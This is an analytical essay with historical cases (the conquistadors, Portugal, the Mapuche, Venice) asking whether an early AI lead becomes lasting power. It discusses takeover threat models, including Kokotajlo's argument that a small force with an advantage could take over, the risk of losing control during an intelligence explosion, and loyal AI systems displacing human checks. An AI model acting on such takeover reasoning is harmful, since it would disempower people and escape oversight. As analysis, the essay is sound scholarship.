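# Does early access to decisive AI capability tend to become lasting concentration of power?

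## What counts as a lead and as lasting power

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much an early lead is worth to the companies and governments competing to build the most capable systems. Some expect the lead to compound until nobody can challenge the leader. Others expect the technology to spread to rivals, as earlier technologies mostly did, and the advantage to wear away. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) observes that the debate often rests on competing intuitions, with no shared way of telling a temporary gain from one that reinforces itself.

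*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that an early lead in AI compounds. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Progress will then depend on how good a developer's existing systems are, so the developer with the best systems will improve fastest and its lead will grow. It could also use the same systems to design weapons and run factories. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and calls it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough if progress were very fast. Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and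 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

On the other view, as Sytsma describes it, rivals invest, imitate and move resources into the new field, and the only real uncertainty is how long they take. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports two more specific doubts. Some writers hold that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear deterrent. Espionage would shorten the lead, while countermeasures would stop its holder from turning it into domination even if it lasted.

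### Leads, and how rivals close them

A technological lead is a period in which one actor can do something useful that its rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do nearly as well. The phrase "a lead in AI" is vaguer. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of the idea that the United States and China are running a single race, Bauschard (2026) asks on which capabilities the leader leads, by how much, and for how long. A country might have the best models and still trail in manufacturing or energy, and Bauschard complains that writers who treat model quality as decisive overlook those other strengths.

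Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others, through trade, copying, hiring, spying or independent discovery. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, puts the connection between the two into an equation. In simplified form, while the leader is ahead:

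$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = R_B + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here $F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ the follower's, $R_B$ what the follower adds each month by its own research, and $\delta$ the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the follower overtakes the leader, the diffusion term drops to zero because there is nothing left to copy.

Suppose the follower does no research of its own and the leader advances at a steady speed $g$. The gap then settles at $g/\delta$, because at that distance the follower gains exactly $g$ per month through diffusion and keeps pace. The follower is then $1/\delta$ months behind, regardless of the leader's speed. If diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, for example, the lag is ten months. But a leader moving five times as fast makes five times as much progress in those ten months, so the same lead in months can mean a small or a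 very large gap in capability.

Several features of AI affect the speed of diffusion. Compute, the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI systems, is much harder to copy than an idea. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites earlier work that gives three reasons: outsiders can detect and count compute, its owners can exclude others from it, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Open-weight models speed diffusion up, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that training produces. A follower who downloads such a model matches it at once, but still needs compute to use it at scale.

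People who expect leads to compound put most weight on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. In the equation, $g$ then grows with $F$ instead of staying steady. This does not guarantee a lasting lead, since followers can have intelligence explosions too. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that the outcome depends on how far behind the followers are when the leader's explosion starts and on how large the leader's first jump is. If the leader's explosion ends early, the followers catch up.

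A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from being early, whether or not it lasts. (Sytsma's glossary defines the term more narrowly, as an initial lead with a time limit.) The benefit can be as small as a few months of higher prices, but the dispute is about whether being early can decide who rules.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that larger claim its standard name, decisive strategic advantage. In the definition that Sytsma quotes, an actor has this advantage when its superiority in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor must be able to prevail over everyone else, including any coalition that forms against it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site, adds that the superiority required changes over time, since a technology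 that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from future attacks by others.

Arriving first is therefore not enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.) If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no level N that gives its holder command over everyone still at level N−1, though people who urge a race seem to imagine one. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, counts a country as keeping the lead if it stays ahead by any margin until it reaches a final milestone. That is a reasonable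 way to score a race with a finishing line, but it doesn't show whether the winner could dominate anyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to explain why a large margin would be hard to build:

- Rivals can steal a model outright. On a scale of five security levels, where the top level means holding off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, the paper places AI companies at about two or three.
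- They can also distil it, which means training their own system on the leader's outputs through its ordinary public service.
- A state that expects to be dominated has strong reasons to sabotage the leader's data centres, or to bomb them.
- The leader has to stay in control of its own AI. An intelligence explosion, the very thing that would open up a large gap, also makes losing control more likely.

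The paper calls none of this conclusive. For example, AI might strengthen defence against theft, and governments might decide against an attack that could start a war. Theft also helps a rival only if it has the skill to run and improve what it has stolen.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used past wars to estimate how large a lead domination would take. He suggests that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. In naval warfare, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. By this estimate, domination takes a lead of roughly thirty years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. If AI made history run ten to a hundred times faster, the lead needed would shrink to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo admitted to being no historian, and later wrote that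 the argument "made a big mistake" and gave up a planned rewrite. The essay is therefore poor evidence that one project could pull that far ahead. The conversion between calendar time and amount of progress still holds, because it is only arithmetic, and it explains why people who expect very fast progress worry about leads of only a few months.

A decisive strategic advantage is also a capacity that its holder may decline to use. Kokotajlo expected that a project which had built safe AI might refrain from taking over the world even if it could.

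### What happens to the power

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Lasting concentration of power is control by a small group, firm or state that outlives the lead that produced it and that others cannot readily reverse. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and entrench an order that nobody can meaningfully contest. A company or an empire can hold power for generations without coming close to that threshold.

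People arguing about AI leads often conflate outcomes that have little in common. Sometimes the lead and the power both fade, as when a firm earns well from having the best product but loses its advantage once competitors match it.

In other cases the leader keeps its power after its lead fades, because while ahead it gained territory, a legal privilege, infrastructure, or customers who cannot easily leave, and it can keep these without staying ahead. *Artificial Intelligence* cites two older accounts of this. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has the means and motive to seek political influence, and that its market power and political power then strengthen each other. Sytsma's companion essay to the RAND report applies similar reasoning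 to AI. It argues that even after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed how efficiency gains could narrow the gap in capability, rivals could still be far behind in using AI across the economy, and further behind in infrastructure.

Power can also last because the lead itself lasts, with the leader moving faster than others can copy. This category includes what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, an AI lead that widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It also includes the dominance doctrine. While the lead lasts, nobody can be sure whether the leader's control would survive losing it.

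If diffusion reliably lets rivals catch up within a year, that is a strong reason to doubt that any lead will last, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the leader will keep power, since a year may be long enough to gain an advantage that remains after rivals have copied its AI capability.

### Who holds it

It also matters whether the holder is a state, a firm, or a small group within a state. A firm is subject to a government that can tax it, break it up or seize it. Firms are also small relative to the world economy. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, while no country accounts for more than about a quarter. A state has no government above it, but it faces other states with armies and sometimes nuclear weapons.

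A small group has a different problem, because the people it must control include the people it relies on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who wants to misuse an organisation of that size needs the cooperation of many of its members. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) found it plausible that the United States could have used its early nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but thought any small group involved would have struggled to do so. Stead and Hobbs expect AI to weaken this check. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and loyal AI systems might do those jobs instead.

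We therefore need to adjust evidence about one kind of holder before applying it to another. The decline of a dominant company under competition law is weak evidence about whether a nuclear-armed state would lose its power. A state's conquests abroad also do not show who will rule at home, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily remain internally stable. Even a successful coup would fall well short of world control, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

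### What a historical case can show

Four facts are needed before any past lead can bear on the dispute:

- how large the lead was, and in what
- how long others took to copy it
- what the leader converted it into while it lasted
- what eventually ended the resulting power

The order of events helps explain why a leader's power ended or lasted. If rivals copied the technology and the leader's power collapsed soon afterwards, diffusion is the likely cause. If the power lasted for generations after the copying, something the leader acquired in the meantime sustained it, and the third fact should identify what that was. If the power ended while the lead was still intact, the cause was something else, perhaps a war, a debt or a quarrel among the rulers.

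People remember famous victories far better than expeditions that vanished, so the well-known historical cases are not an even sample. In the discussion under Grace's post, a commenter offered the Spanish conquests in America as an example of decisive strategic advantage. A few hundred men had conquered a large empire, and the commenter argued that this was no fluke because it had happened at least twice, under Cortés and Pizarro. Others replied that European diseases had done much of the damage, and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in numbers far beyond a few hundred. Whatever caused the two victories, they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that a small force with better technology nearly always wins, while two in forty would suggest that it nearly always loses.

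An estimate of how often leads become lasting power should count actors who held a lead but never tried to turn it into power, as well as those who tried and failed. Both groups go missing, which makes lasting power look like a more common result than it is. Studying what ended regimes adds the opposite bias, because it covers only power that has already ended and so makes all power look temporary.

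Individual cases can still reveal mechanisms and refute claims that something always or never happens. For example, one ruler who stayed in control for a century after rivals had caught up shows that catching up does not by itself end a ruler's power. Estimating how often power outlasts a lead requires a sample that includes failures and unused leads.

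## Spain and Portugal overseas, 1500–1800

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish expeditions overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest states in the Americas, and Portuguese fleets seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. The two countries set out at about the same time with much the same weapons, but Spain kept its American empire for three centuries, while Portugal lost most of its position in Asia within about a century and a half.

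### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent city-state. Its leaders told him they had been at war with the Aztecs for over a hundred years, according to a memoir by the soldier Bernal Díaz, excerpted in *Tlaxcalan Leaders Tell Cortés about the Mexicas and Their History* (Fitch 2004). Cortés entered the capital, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rebelled and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. The Spaniards lost many more men on the retreat before the Tlaxcalans took them in and helped them recover (American Historical Association, *The Reconquest of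 Mexico*).

Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, after Cortés had lost the city and a few months before he came back. It killed the new emperor. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats for fighting on the lake and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. On those figures, at most about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. The city still held out for three months.

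The allies had their own reasons for fighting. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, points out that a Mexican imperial city usually taxed its subjects and left them to run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans could therefore expect the fall of the Aztecs to leave them freer. They had no experience of an empire that ruled directly, which is what Spain was building. The alliance still divided them. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes a Tlaxcalan war leader who opposed it but led ten thousand men into Tenochtitlan in 1521.

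Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses, just as a civil war there was ending. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed him and overwhelmed a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Atahualpa paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, but Pizarro executed him. The Spaniards then allied with some Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco rebelled in 1536. His army of over 100,000 besieged 190 Spaniards in Cuzco for a year and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but could not retake the city. Spain did not complete its control of the region until 1572.

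### The case for treating them as precedents

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) disputes the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a far larger society quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and strategy, little knowledge of the place, and fighting within its own ranks. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of its conquest.

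Kokotajlo did not think technology alone was enough for conquest. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thought they would have lacked strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributed to experience. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never heard of the fall of the Aztecs.

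Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. His two main replies were that disease played no part in the success of Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, and that if an epidemic had killed nine in ten of the people Cortés faced, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered his men. His critics answered that a state which loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than its population.

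In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020), Kokotajlo predicted what a detailed history would show, gave each prediction a probability, and scored the results after reading it. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%, because Cortés had already controlled Mexico for several months through the captive emperor. Smallpox had also ravaged his allies in Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns.

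Committing to predictions in advance was a good precaution, but William Prescott's book, from the 1840s, was a poor one to test them on. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books by historians who have moved away from Prescott's story, in which bold Europeans act and indigenous people have secondary roles. Anyone who relies on that story is likely to credit the Spaniards with too much of the victory.

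### What historians credit

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the best-known of the newer accounts, gives little credit to guns in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Cannon were few and hard to move without roads, powder got damp in the tropics, and a man with a firearm was lucky to get off one shot before using it as a club. Restall gives more credit to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexico. A Spaniard could fight for hours with only light wounds.

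Restall attributes the success of the Spanish expeditions to the combination of steel swords, disease and divisions among the native peoples. Swords kept the Spaniards alive long enough for allies to rescue them, while epidemics disrupted the defence. He argues that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

Many conquistador expeditions failed. Restall says that failures outnumbered successes, whereas Kokotajlo had denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". They are counting different things. Kokotajlo had in mind the Aztec and Inca empires, which both fell, while Restall's examples of failure include early campaigns in Yucatan, the mountains of Oaxaca and the Amazon, where there was no large empire to capture. A centralised state may have been an easier target, because an invader who seized the ruler could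 issue orders through him and then take over a working system of taxes and labour. If so, the victories over the Aztecs and Incas are a poor guide to how a small force would do against a decentralised society.

Disease alone doesn't explain the conquests either. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman points out that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, although he could then replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to fight a bitter siege, and some scholars doubt that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Hoffman attributes much of the later fall in population to the conquest itself, as people fled from war and Spaniards forced survivors to work away from their families. He also notes that Chinese, Ottoman or Indian invaders would have had the same immunity, so disease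 cannot explain why the invaders were European.

The role of allies is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo acknowledges it and counts winning allies over as part of the Spaniards' skill. But allies supplied perhaps 99% of the army in Mexico, which makes the conquest an example of a small partner coming to dominate a winning coalition. That is still alarming, and arguably closer to how a small group with advanced AI might proceed, but a potential victim could defend against it by refusing to join the coalition.

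The Spanish lead was also probably more than modest. Horses and iron weapons had been common in Europe and Asia for more than two thousand years, and the Americas had neither. A Spanish soldier of 1520 was only slightly better equipped than an Ottoman one, but against an Aztec he had the advantage of improvements made since the Bronze Age. The Portuguese are a better example of a small force with a small lead.

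### The Portuguese in Asia

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. Between 1507 and 1515, Albuquerque captured Muscat, Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and local allies. The Portuguese planned to hold the ports that controlled the main sea routes and make everyone else's trade depend on their permission. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, records a Portuguese failure at Jeddah in 1517. Both ports were on the Red Sea route, which stayed open. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to say that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

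The Portuguese advantage was at sea. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) describes a battle off the Malabar coast in 1502, in which 18 Portuguese ships met an Indian fleet of about 90. The Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing heavy guns at the waterline, then turned and did it again. The Indian ships had many guns, but all were too small to damage a hull.

Opponents adapted quickly. Six years later, at Chaul, an Egyptian fleet with Indian auxiliaries defeated a Portuguese squadron that was short of gunpowder. The Portuguese won at Diu in 1509, but Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute that victory mainly to the governor of Diu abandoning his Egyptian allies. When Albuquerque attacked Goa in 1510, both sides used artillery. In 1513 he told his king that Goa now made better iron guns than Germany did.

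Some Indian states had firearms before the Portuguese came, and by 1520 the weapons were widespread in the Deccan, the plateau of central and southern India. Ottoman gunners and European deserters brought their knowledge with them when they took jobs with Indian rulers. There were perhaps 5,000 of these deserters in the region by 1600. The catch-up lag was therefore under twenty years for guns, but it was much longer for fortresses. Indian rulers made little effort to copy the low, angled European design, and Portuguese forts built that way usually held out against local armies.

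Kokotajlo is right that disease had nothing to do with Albuquerque's victories. A small force with a limited lead did beat larger, well-armed opponents. But it won only ports and a share of the sea trade, and never came close to ruling India. Merchants from Kerala kept trading with the Red Sea in defiance of Portuguese patrols. The Mughals, who ruled most of northern India, attacked the Portuguese settlement at Hughli in 1632 and won. Kokotajlo's essay combines the large conquests of the Spanish with the small lead of the Portuguese, but none of his three cases had both.

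In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues that the methods which transformed war inside Europe were absent from its overseas expeditions. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference to powerful states. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) makes the case at length, and one review quotes its statement that expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". Evidence from Asia supports his argument. According to a Macmillan textbook, the only places Europeans controlled politically there in this period were some of the Spice Islands, parts of Java and the Philippines.

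Hoffman gives technology far more weight than Sharman does. He counts 35% of the globe as under European control by 1800, when industry had barely begun to change war. They disagree partly because they define the technology differently. Hoffman's "gunpowder technology" covers swords, armour, supply and discipline as well as guns, so Pizarro's ambush counts as a use of it. Sharman denies the importance of a narrower set of innovations. Hoffman's 35% also includes large parts of the Americas that Europeans claimed but barely governed.

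Hoffman attributes Europe's lead to its rulers, who fought each other almost constantly, spent heavily on gunpowder weapons and learned from each war. This process kept renewing Europe's lead, and by 1914 Europeans had gained control of 84% of the globe. But the same rivalry made it very hard for any one European state to stay ahead of the others.

### Why Spain kept its empire and Portugal did not

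Portugal lost its naval lead in Asia in the seventeenth century. It had used that lead to make merchant ships buy passes, collect customs duties in captured ports, and maintain a chain of forts, all of which depended on having the strongest fleet. An English and Persian force took Hormuz in 1622. The Dutch East India Company, with similar ships and more of them, took Malacca in 1641, Colombo in 1656 and Cochin in 1663. *Portuguese-Dutch naval war in Asia in the 17th Century* concludes that Portugal's experience against Asian opponents had left it inferior to the Dutch only to a limited extent.

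In America, Spain took over sources of wealth and the top levels of government but left much below them unchanged. The crown gave conquerors the right to collect tribute and labour from particular native communities, and Spaniards acquired land and opened silver mines. Royal officials and judges took the highest positions in government. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a study guide, quotes Restall's description of native communities as "self-governing sources of labor". Tlaxcala, for example, remained semi-autonomous for the rest of the sixteenth century as a recognised "Indian Republic". Local self-government was cheap to run and gave local nobles a reason to cooperate.

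By the end of the sixteenth century, horses and steel were no longer new to anyone in Mexico or Peru, yet Spanish rule continued for more than two hundred years. A rebel could get a sword, but he also had to overcome officials, militias, rival communities and nobles whose positions came from the crown. The system ended when Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808 and removed its king. American-born descendants of the settlers had always had European weapons, but now the government they obeyed had broken down. They led many of the wars of independence, and Spain had lost the whole mainland by 1826.

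The conquerors who held the early lead on the ground did not keep power. Cortés lost the government of Mexico within a few years, and in 1535 a viceroy arrived to rule it. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and his brother Gonzalo was executed in 1548 after leading a revolt. Power went to the crown, which could appoint the conquerors' replacements, control their legal titles and send more soldiers.

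Gordon, in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, reports Sharman's contrast between the great land empires of Asia, which lasted for centuries, and European empires held together by sea, which lasted for decades. Spanish America doesn't fit this contrast well, because it depended on an ocean crossing but lasted three hundred years. The difference seems to be that Spain held territory overseas. Portugal's record also suggests this. In Brazil it took land, ran plantations with enslaved workers, and ruled until 1822. It kept Goa, where it had territory and strong walls, until 1961, long after it had lost command of the sea.

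This was only partly a matter of choice. Albuquerque could not have divided up India among his officers, because the Indian states were too strong. Epidemics and collapsing populations made it easier for Spain to hold what it had taken. A leader can turn a temporary advantage into land and offices only where the people who already hold them cannot prevent it.

### The Mapuche

The Mapuche of southern Chile copied Spanish methods before Spain had secured their land. Spaniards under Governor Pedro de Valdivia moved into their territory around 1550. Lautaro, a Mapuche who had learned about horses as Valdivia's servant, led an army that defeated and killed Valdivia in 1553. Over the following decades the Mapuche acquired herds of horses, fought as cavalry and used long pikes against Spanish riders. They killed another governor in 1598 and soon drove the Spaniards out of the Spanish towns south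 of the Biobío river. In 1641 Spain agreed to treat the river as a frontier.

Manco Inca's followers in Peru also captured Spanish horses and weapons, but by the time they had learned to use them, Spaniards held Cuzco and had thousands of Andean allies, and it was too late to undo the conquest. The same kind of diffusion happened early enough in Chile to stop the conquest there.

Besides having horses, the Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to occupy. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* made the same point about the Maya, who were already fragmented and proved more resilient than the Aztecs. Southern Chile also offered less silver than Peru, so Spain had less reason to keep paying for the war. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of copying, but the case does show that a follower can hold off a leader without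 matching it in everything. The Mapuche never had many guns, but they only needed to make conquest more expensive than it was worth.

The Mapuche caught up with sixteenth-century weapons and kept their independence for some three hundred years, while conquering them remained expensive. They lost it between 1861 and 1883, when the Chilean republic, by then equipped with modern rifles and the telegraph, occupied their lands.

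## Venice: merchants who made their power hereditary

Unlike the conquistadors, who lost their power to the crown, Venetian merchant families who had grown rich early took over the government. From 1297 they made seats in it hereditary, and their regime lasted until 1797. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) uses council lists, trading contracts and marriage records to reconstruct how they did it.

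Venice owed much of its early advantage over other trading cities to a political bargain. In 1082 the Byzantine emperor needed ships to stop a Norman invasion, and the Venetians supplied them in exchange for duty-free access to 23 of his most important ports. They also received wharves and buildings in Constantinople, his capital, where they became the first foreign traders with their own quarter. In 1204 they helped capture Constantinople, and Venice took colonies across the eastern Mediterranean. But it never monopolized the region's trade, and it was still fighting Genoa in 1380.

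### A contract for people without capital

A trading voyage cost far more than most Venetians owned, and a lender could not easily seize collateral that was at sea. The colleganza, a contract between an investor who stayed at home and a merchant who travelled, avoided both problems. The investor supplied money or goods, and the merchant took them abroad to trade. In the most common version, the investor put up all the capital, took three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss. Merchants elsewhere in Europe used the same kind of contract, called the commenda.

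In August 1199, for example, Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario, who was sailing to Constantinople. A successful voyage could double the money, in which case Agadi would get back his 300 pounds plus 225 of the profit, and Stagnario would keep the other 75 despite having invested no money. If bad luck reduced the 300 pounds to 200, Agadi would lose 100, and Stagnario would earn nothing and owe only the remaining 200. If Stagnario broke the terms, he would owe double the capital and profit.

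Stagnario's grandfather had been a slave. By 1207 Stagnario was an adviser to the Venetian governor in Constantinople and rich enough to invest in other people's voyages. His rise was unusually steep, but many historians agree that the colleganza let poor men enter long-distance trade, and in Venice wealth from trade brought political standing.

### How trade first widened power

The office of doge, Venice's head of state, was once nearly hereditary. Every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, took the office after leading a revolt. Later doges could not appoint their successors, and had to consult two judges and abide by their decisions. In 1172 a crowd killed a doge who had returned from a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading merchants used the vacancy to set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Over the next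 twenty years the Council took over most of the doge's powers.

This was a victory for merchants more than for ordinary Venetians, whose popular assembly lost influence over the choice of doge. A few families also dominated the Council, with 21 of them holding half the seats in the 1260s. That count comes from Puga and Trefler, who compiled 8,178 names from the Council's surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296 and grouped them by family.

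New families could still win seats, though. By the 1290s, 50 families that had held no seats in the 1260s held 13% of the total, and most of them were in long-distance trade. Of the 162 families that had held seats in the 1260s, 47 no longer held any. Even some of the greatest families fell in rank. The Falier family, which had produced two doges, dropped from sixth place to seventeenth by number of seats.

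### How the leading families closed the Council

The established families were therefore still well ahead in the 1290s, but others were catching up, so the families changed the rules of entry. Four proposals to restrict membership failed between 1286 and 1296, but a fifth passed in February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could return with the support of just 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council, which older families controlled. Outsiders found it much harder to get in. Further laws tightened the rules until, in 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could take a seat.

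The Council more than doubled in size during the closure, from about 415 members to around 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had no seats just before the closure began. The leading families let in people who might otherwise have led a revolt.

Puga and Trefler explain the sequence with a model. Let $I$ be the share of Venetians inside the Council, $E$ the share whom a new restriction would harm, and $\beta$ the strength of one insider relative to one outsider. Insiders control the state's forces, so $\beta$ is greater than 1. A revolt succeeds if

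$$\beta I < E$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 3. If insiders are 10% of the population and merchants who hope for a seat are 40%, closing the Council is dangerous, because the insiders' strength of 30 is less than the merchants' 40. Trade then makes more merchants rich. Once insiders are 15% and hopeful merchants 35%, the insiders can close the Council safely, because 45 is more than 35. They still can't ban outsiders from the best trade, since that would harm the other 85%. But if they first admit enough newcomers to reach 25%, their strength of 75 matches that of the remaining 75%, which in the model is enough to defeat a revolt.

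Puga and Trefler chose the model's settings to fit Venice, so its match with events is not independent evidence for it. The model can still explain why families who wanted to exclude others first admitted some of them.

The insiders also needed force. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono led eleven companions into the Council chamber, apparently to kill several members and make the rest readmit the excluded. The authorities had overheard the plot and executed all twelve that night. An armed rising in 1310 came closer to succeeding, but a defector revealed it and a storm cut communications between the rebel groups. Within weeks the government set up the Council of Ten, a secret body that later acquired its own police. Some historians attribute the risings to personal grudges or feuds between clans, so they may not reflect opposition to the closure itself.

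Historians have also disputed how much the closure changed. One older argument was that the Council stayed open to new families for another seventy or eighty years. Puga and Trefler reply that nearly all these admissions came before 1310. They also find that established families dropped out at a rate of 1.2% a year before the closure and only 0.14% a year between 1323 and 1500.

### The galley trade

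After the Council closed, its members turned to the most profitable part of the economy, the galley trade in silk, spices and bullion. Most galleys had been privately owned, but during the 1320s the state began to own them and auction the right to operate them on each voyage. Only nobles, meaning members of the Council's hereditary families, could bid. A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which made it much harder for a poor man to start out as Stagnario had, though the state enforced that law only in some years.

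To see whether commoners' participation in trade fell, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and found 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They counted merchants as commoners if their families had not sat in the Council between 1261 and 1323. Commoners took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one contract after 1323.

No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, and few survive from later. Different notaries might also have served different kinds of client. Puga and Trefler checked for this by following one notary who worked throughout the change. Commoners appeared in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317 to 1323 and in 1 of 34 from 1324 to 1342. The drop in commoners' participation therefore looks real, though it applies to the richest trade, and commoners went on shipping bulk goods on less profitable routes.

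Over the next two centuries, a smaller group of nobles pushed most of the others out of the galley trade. A galley's cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, and families pooled the money through marriage instead of seeking outside investors. By the early sixteenth century, 12 families held about half the shares in the trade. They also fixed prices. In 1506, one merchant told his son to agree with the other galley operators on a low price for buying wool in Valencia, and the operators then colluded to sell it at a high price in Venice.

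Puga and Trefler used 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599 to work out which families were best connected to other well-connected ones. No regular wealth records exist for the period, so they treated these connections as a sign of wealth, and the ranking agrees fairly well with a tax assessment of 1379. Every family in the top tenth of the ranking for the 1400s had been in the top quarter by Council seats before the closure. None of the families newly admitted during the closure became important in the network.

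### Power after the commercial lead

Many nobles became poor in the late fourteenth century, but they kept their seats and votes in the Council. In 1367 they used those votes to give the Council control over appointments to government jobs, and later laws reserved some of these jobs for poor nobles. Even a family that had failed in trade for generations could therefore have a share in governing Venice and a reason to defend the system.

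The regime also outlasted the city's commercial lead. Portuguese ships began bringing spices round Africa soon after 1500, and Dutch and English merchants later competed with Venetians in the Mediterranean. By the mid-sixteenth century, manufacturing mattered more to the Venetian economy than maritime trade. The nobles may have contributed to this shift. One historian cited by Puga and Trefler argues that monopoly in the galley trade drove many of them out of shipping, though that effect is hard to separate from the effects of the new ocean routes and the wars with the Ottomans.

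Venice grew weaker relative to other states, but the hereditary Council went on governing it. In the seventeenth century the Council sold seats to rich newcomers to pay for war, but the existing nobles decided whom to admit and at what price. In 1797, about three centuries after Vasco da Gama sailed for India, the Council voted to dissolve itself with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon.

Venice shows that early winners can shut newcomers out of power even while rivals are catching up. The great families only had to be strong enough in 1297 to change the requirement for gaining power from wealth to ancestry. After that, they could keep power without staying richer than every newcomer. But Venice is one case, and an exceptionally durable one, so it cannot show how often early winners succeed in doing this.

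### Family advantage without political control

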